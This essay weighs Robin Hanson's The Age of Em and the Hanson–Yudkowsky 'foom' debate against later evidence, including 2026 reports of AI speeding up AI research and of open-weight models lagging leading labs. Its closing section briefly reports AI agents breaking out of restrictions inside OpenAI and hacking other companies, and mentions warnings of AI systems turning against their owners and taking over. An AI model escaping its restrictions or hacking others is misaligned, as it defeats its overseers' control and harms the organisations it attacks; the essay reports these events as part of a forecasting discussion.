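Caplan accepts that copying would push wages down, but he disagrees with Hanson mainly about who would be copied. He argues that an employer who could choose anyone would choose "robot-like" people who work constantly and never complain, and would then enslave them. On Bet On It, he argues that the only selfish reason not to enslave docile workers is uncertainty about what they can do. Copying would remove that uncertainty, he says, because an owner could test a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives and require all the others to perform as well.

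Hanson thinks the best guide to what ems would be like is the most productive people alive today, who aren't robot-like at all. Threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work, and low em wages would leave little profit in owning slaves. He adds in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would come either from people who expected decent treatment or from people killed against their will.

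To test how much of the book depends on this, Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan judged them 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson used Caplan's notes and counted 63 percent wrong, or 31 percent if ems aren't robot-like. So about half the disagreement comes from the premise that ems would be robot-like. Hanson has the better evidence, but nearly all of it concerns workers who can quit, so it can't show how much work an owner could get from a mind that starts every morning from the same saved state.

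Caplan also complains on Econlib (2016) that only about 2 percent of the book deals with biological humans. He says an author who was really neutral about whether ems are people would have given humans about half. Hanson replies that little happens to humans in the em era, and that avoiding words like "people" for ems would have made the book unreadable. This reply works for his predictions, which concern how ems behave, but not for his suggestion that the em world scores well on how many creatures find their lives worth living. That score is meaningless if ems feel nothing, as Caplan suspects.

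### Whether anything human would survive

Alexander takes Caplan's worry further, arguing that even if employers start with lively, well-rounded people, they can alter the emulated minds. He expects employers to give ems the equivalent of permanent stimulants, suppress their sexuality, and control their brains' reward centers. The result would differ little from what he calls the "Ascended Economy", his reading of the philosopher Nick Land, in which companies trade with one another and grow without anyone left to benefit.

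Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that human traits exist because they were useful. Breaks make people more productive, he argues, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love helps maintain working relationships, so an employer who removed these traits would get a worse worker. He says Alexander, who holds a demanding job and writes long essays on the side, is the sort of person the em economy would copy unchanged.

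That seems plausible for the first ems. But usefulness to our ancestors is weak evidence of usefulness to an em firm, and employers could test this on thousands of identical copies. Hanson himself wrote in 1994 that uploads would let experimenters rerun trials of drugs or even torture from identical starting points, and that if such methods worked, someone would probably use them. He suspected that ordinary human variety would make them unnecessary. In his reply to Alexander, he limits his claim to the early em era and offers no long-term assurance.

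### How much confidence the method deserves

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 technical roadmap for brain emulation, thinks Hanson spends too little effort showing that ems are possible. In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he also warns about Hanson's use of a single detailed scenario, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be true. Hanson gives his exact scenario much less than a one-in-a-thousand chance, but expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of futures that meet his key assumptions and at least 10 percent of all futures. Taken at face value, those figures suggest that Hanson gave the assumptions about a one-in-three chance.

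Baum finds some of the extrapolation strained. Hanson supports his claim about em cities partly with a news article on Amazon's data centers, and his pages on prediction markets, which he has promoted for decades, seem to be aimed at present-day society. Hanson answers that urban economics supports the claim about cities well enough, since virtual meetings remove the traffic that limits cities today. He also expects a more competitive world to adopt better institutions along with better machines. The first answer is stronger because economists broadly understand why firms cluster, while Hanson's critics often dispute which institutions are better.

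### Emulations or designed AI first

The scenario assumes that ems arrive while designed AI is still less than halfway to human ability. Hanson based this on informal conversations with AI researchers. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he said that those with at least twenty years in their field typically told him it had come 5 to 10 percent of the way in that time. At that rate, the rest would take two to four centuries. Alexander objected that Hanson was setting aside large surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI within fifty years, while asking no neuroscientists about emulation. He also pointed out that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology, giving the example of the Wright brothers' plane, which didn't flap its wings.

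By 2026 the evidence strongly favors Alexander. The largest complete wiring maps at the level of single synapses come from adult fruit flies. One model built from such a map has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimeter, about 0.2 percent of the brain. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully checked neurons in it. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

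Turning a map into a working mind is harder still. Scientists have had the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, for nearly four decades, yet the best model of it can crawl but can't learn. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems presented a virtual fly whose modeled brain drives a simulated body, though the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls it "very much a work-in-progress". Two weeks later, The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that a network based on the worm's wiring could also drive a digital fly, so a walking fly is weak evidence that anyone has captured a fly's brain.

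Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists, who on average gave about a 40 percent chance that an emulation of a human brain might one day be possible, according to Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead*. They disagreed about which physical features store a memory, and therefore about what a scanner would have to record.

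Cost is the other obstacle. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that one human emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $40,000 an hour, and would run at one to five times human speed. The thousand hours of legal work would cost $8 million to $40 million. If computing prices halved every two years, as in Hanson's 1998 model, it would take about 15 years for the cost of an em running at human speed to fall to that of a lawyer at $200 an hour. Designed AI already does a lot of paid writing and programming, and can produce a 2,000-word memo for a few cents.

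Hanson told Alexander, fairly, that he had never claimed much expertise on this point. But unless an em era comes before advanced AI, the world the book describes probably won't exist. Emulations may still come later, with AI's help. The LessWrong analysis includes a guess that the first human emulation would take about another year even after human-level AI arrives, because people or robots would still have to slice, stain and image a real brain.

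### What carries over to AI agents

Much of the economics of ems also applies to other AI. Sandberg makes this point when he calls copyable workers "economic plutonium", whether they are ems or AI. If a system can do skilled work and run in many copies, a firm can train it once and deploy thousands, and competition pushes the price of the work toward the cost of hardware. Firms would also use short-lived copies and concentrate on a few originals, with a handful of AI models in place of Hanson's 1,000 clans. If the systems can do nearly every job, human income would also shift from wages to capital.

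The wage argument changes in one respect for AI agents. Ems bargain for themselves, so competition among them lowers their pay, whereas an AI agent usually gets no pay and the company that owns the model sets the price of its work. If only a few companies have good models, that price can stay well above the cost of hardware.

Other predictions depend on evidence about human psychology. Hanson uses it to predict that ems will work twelve-hour days, peak at age 50, form loyal clans, and retire, marry and pray. Much of his hope that humans will keep their property rests on the same kind of evidence. He expects ems to respect human property partly because they will have social ties to humans and will become vulnerable retirees themselves. AI agents may have neither reason, so the comparison with retirees is much weaker for them.

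## The dispute over a sudden takeoff by one AI project

Hanson's hope that humans will keep their property assumes that no single project ends up more powerful than everyone else combined. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks one could. They once shared the blog Overcoming Bias, and in late 2008 they argued about this in a long series of posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly.

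People can disagree separately about how soon human-level AI will come, how fast the world will change afterwards, and whether the gains will stay with one project, though they often treat foom as one claim. Hanson and Yudkowsky were fairly close on timing at first. In *Setting the Stage*, an early post in the debate, Hanson wrote that both of them thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. Hanson also expects very fast change, with the economy doubling every few weeks or months. He denies that the takeoff would be local, with one project outgrowing the rest of the world. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

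### Yudkowsky's argument and Hanson's answers

Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself would use each improvement to find the next one. People have improved their tools for millennia, but their brains have stayed much the same. He compared the AI's self-improvement to a nuclear pile, in which each splitting atom splits *k* more on average. If each improvement leads to *k* more of the same size, and *k* is below one, a single improvement grows to a total of 1/(1 − *k*). The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *k* reaches one, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would either fizzle out or explode, because growth at a pace people could follow would need returns to diminish at just the right rate.

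Hanson answers that economies have always used their gains to produce further gains, and that the usual result is steady exponential growth. That is a good reason to doubt that steady growth requires a lucky coincidence, but we can't infer from it what happens when the researchers themselves improve, which Yudkowsky thinks is new.

The next premise is that a few insights can matter enormously. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan, yet humans dominate the planet. An AI project might find a similarly small change with similarly large effects. Hanson attributes most of humans' success to culture. Once people could copy one another's discoveries, knowledge accumulated, and an able adult today has learned a vast number of separate things. He reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that language and culture came from several modest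 brain improvements rather than a new architecture.

These explanations are more compatible than they sounded in the debate. If a modest change let culture begin, then a small change did have enormous effects, though they took a very long time to build up. Hanson also doubted that a small project could accumulate insights fast enough to overtake the world. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply its ability by about a million, and he thought even that would be nowhere near enough.

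Finally, Yudkowsky argues that the leader's advantage compounds before rivals can copy it. Hanson replied that the gap between the best competitor and the others is wide when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when winning one round brings more resources for the next. The gap narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms buy from one another, since a winner's suppliers then gain too. All known life descends from a single winner, but the results of farming and industry were much less unequal, which Hanson attributes mainly to information leaking more easily.

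Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list. He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next improvement, and said he focused mostly on that. The two therefore disagreed mainly about how much weight to give each factor.

### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson had opened the debate by asking readers to imagine a venture capitalist considering a company called UberTool. People use some tools to improve others, and these relations can form loops. When the loops are short and each tool greatly helps improve the next, a whole set of tools can improve quickly. UberTool plans to improve its tools in such a burst, keep the main improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that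 such bursts usually end quickly, and that no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Few groups have had such a head start on such a general technology. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools never seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have saved the team. Most tools need thousands of small insights to work well, and those usually come from a large community of builders and users.

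Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop wasn't recursive enough, since a mouse speeds up only a small part of what a researcher does. That is fair, but it makes Engelbart weak evidence for either side, because we can learn little about a strong loop from the failure of a weak one. Carl Shulman offered a closer parallel in a guest post. A team that built the first working emulation could copy its best researchers and set them to improving emulations, so the route to machine intelligence that Hanson himself expected might produce a runaway leader.

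### From the live debate to AlphaGo Zero

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm in New York. Hanson concluded afterwards that they disagreed about how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general would be. He was skeptical that "intelligence" was a single property that a researcher could simply increase. In *The Betterness Explosion*, a satirical post from the same summer, he imagined someone discovering a grand theory of "betterness", using it to get better at finding betterness, and soon improving everything.

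In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to frame the argument in economic terms. The paper centers on the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much extra ability an AI gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He took human evolution as evidence that these returns don't fall steeply, since natural selection kept favoring larger brains over millions of years. He also objected to treating AI as the next item in Hanson's series of growth modes, because human brains stayed roughly constant through both farming and industry. That objection is sound, but evidence that larger brains were advantageous has very little bearing on whether one project would keep the gains. Yudkowsky also treated much of the subject as open and in need of formal models.

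Hanson remained unconvinced. In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a response to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he complained that Bostrom analyzed the consequences of a foom at length without arguing that we should expect one.

In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, without studying human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind had thrown away centuries of human Go knowledge and got a stronger player with a simpler design. On Hanson's account, such knowledge should have been hard to do without. Hanson answered that he had never denied that simple methods solve some problems. Go has fixed rules and allows unlimited practice, and one such success doesn't show that most human work is similar.

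Hanson was right about Go, but his view fits language models less well. In 2019 he still thought intelligence depended mainly on having many tools, none of them fully general. Since then, developers have used one broad training recipe to make models that write, program and do mathematics. These models gained broad ability before any AI was redesigning itself, and Yudkowsky has had to revise his picture too. He remarked that deep learning generalized earlier than he had argued it would.

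In 2008 Hanson praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. He suspected that AI needed far more content and that researchers overrated clever architecture. Machine learning has since worked far better than hand entry, but his hunch looks better now than it did then, because language models get much of their ability from an enormous stock of human writing.

### Lumpiness and the long timeline

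Hanson's later posts focused the dispute on lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large advances that one team can hold. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he explained why lumpiness also matters for timing. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance is half a percent each year, or about 5 percent over the next decade. If it depends on many small steps, those that take longer than expected mostly offset those that take less time. With a hundred independent steps of similar average length, the total time typically varies by about 10 percent, so the chance of finishing within a decade is practically zero.

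Hanson had several reasons to expect AI to advance in small steps. The most-cited papers receive a fairly small part of all citations, and the pattern is the same in every academic field. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives have also risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. He granted that AlphaGo was a large step, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing. The demonstrations of earlier AI booms had impressed people just as much, and he saw no sign that this boom was different.

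Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. This estimate was the weak point in his argument. Luck matters less when progress comes in small steps, but he could still be wrong about how many steps remain or how quickly researchers will take them. He still relied on what veteran AI researchers had told him to estimate both.

His stated view has changed little. In *AI Risk, Again*, a March 2023 recap quoted in the critical LessWrong reply *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he still expected the shift to faster growth "sometime in the next few centuries". He expected the shift to last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months. He showed no sign of having changed his mind in his May 2025 note on the automation study.

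### AI research speeds up

The long timeline has held up poorly, because by late 2026 AI was doing enough research at Anthropic, a leading developer, to speed up the improvement of its own successors. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

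METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning about causes.

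In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, calculated what such a speed-up implies. Progress in AI comes from more training compute and from better methods, which get more out of each unit of compute. If compute grows no faster than before, all of the acceleration must come from better methods. If compute used to contribute growth at a rate *c* and methods at a rate *m*, methods must now contribute 2*m* + *c* to double the total. That is 2.5 to 3 times their old rate if *c* is between half of *m* and *m*. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

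Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labor, so researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's guess to about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

Hanson's UberTool no longer looks fanciful now that a company is using its product to improve that product, with an effect large enough to measure. The same calculation also supports Hanson's position, because a tenfold gain in labor only doubles overall progress. The rest depends on chips, which Anthropic needs other firms to make. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Chips could still become the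 limit, and a year of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether they will.

Today's AI systems improved in public over several years, at large companies with many customers, and became commercially important well before they could do much of their own research. This counts against the part of Yudkowsky's picture in which a powerful AI appears suddenly from an obscure project.

### Whether the leader pulls away

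Hanson has done much better so far on locality. In November 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was close to outgrowing the other, let alone the world. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one combined index of ability that month and trailed it by three points on another.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how far the followers are behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete. The gap is wider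 in hacking, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The trend is more informative than any single gap. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. Other major releases lagged by varying amounts, up to 175 days for Ergo. The lag of the best followers should have grown if the leaders had been speeding up while everyone else kept to the old pace, but it didn't. Information probably leaks much as Hanson expected. Even a large advance may not stay with its inventor. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google's rivals built on it.

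Still, these figures cover only public models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Labs also try to prevent leaks. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to remove information that could speed up other developers.

A steady lag in days also becomes a larger gap in ability as progress speeds up. A 93-day lead is worth about six months of progress at the old rate if the pace doubles, and two and a half years if it rises tenfold. To stay equally close in ability, followers would have to keep shortening the lag. The evidence so far goes against a local takeoff, but it comes from a period when the fastest lab was perhaps twice as fast as before, and Yudkowsky's argument is about much greater speeds.

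### Waiting for concrete systems

Hanson therefore concluded that most work on AI safety could wait, because later researchers would know more and have more resources, and because useful work on a problem usually starts from concrete designs. He agreed that a foom would be an exception, since nobody would know when it was coming or be able to act once it began. But he thought a foom unlikely, and expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. When AI Impacts asked about building up a research field early, he compared it to asking people in the year 1000 to study nuclear war. He said a field is worth building when the time it takes to build roughly matches the time until people need it.

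That rule is sensible, but in hindsight it counts against the advice Hanson drew from it. If a new research field takes about a decade to mature, 2019 was hardly too early to prepare for systems that were speeding up AI research by 2026. His advice depended on his timeline at least as much as on his doubts about foom.

The case for early work also doesn't require a local takeoff. Paul Christiano had argued by 2019 that AI could go badly without one. Hanson took this as a version of the familiar problem of agents who don't do what their employers want, and replied that economists hadn't found the problem to be worse with smarter agents. He later reported, somewhat baffled, that Christiano said this wasn't the argument. Similar AI systems at several competing companies could all turn against their owners, and it would help little that the companies were evenly matched. According to Mowshowitz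 (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano was warning by November 2026 of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

Early signs of trouble did appear, as Hanson predicted. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recount that AI agents began breaking out of their restrictions inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. By their account, OpenAI disclosed only part of this at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it was much worse than the first announcements implied. A less dramatic sign may have been missed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.
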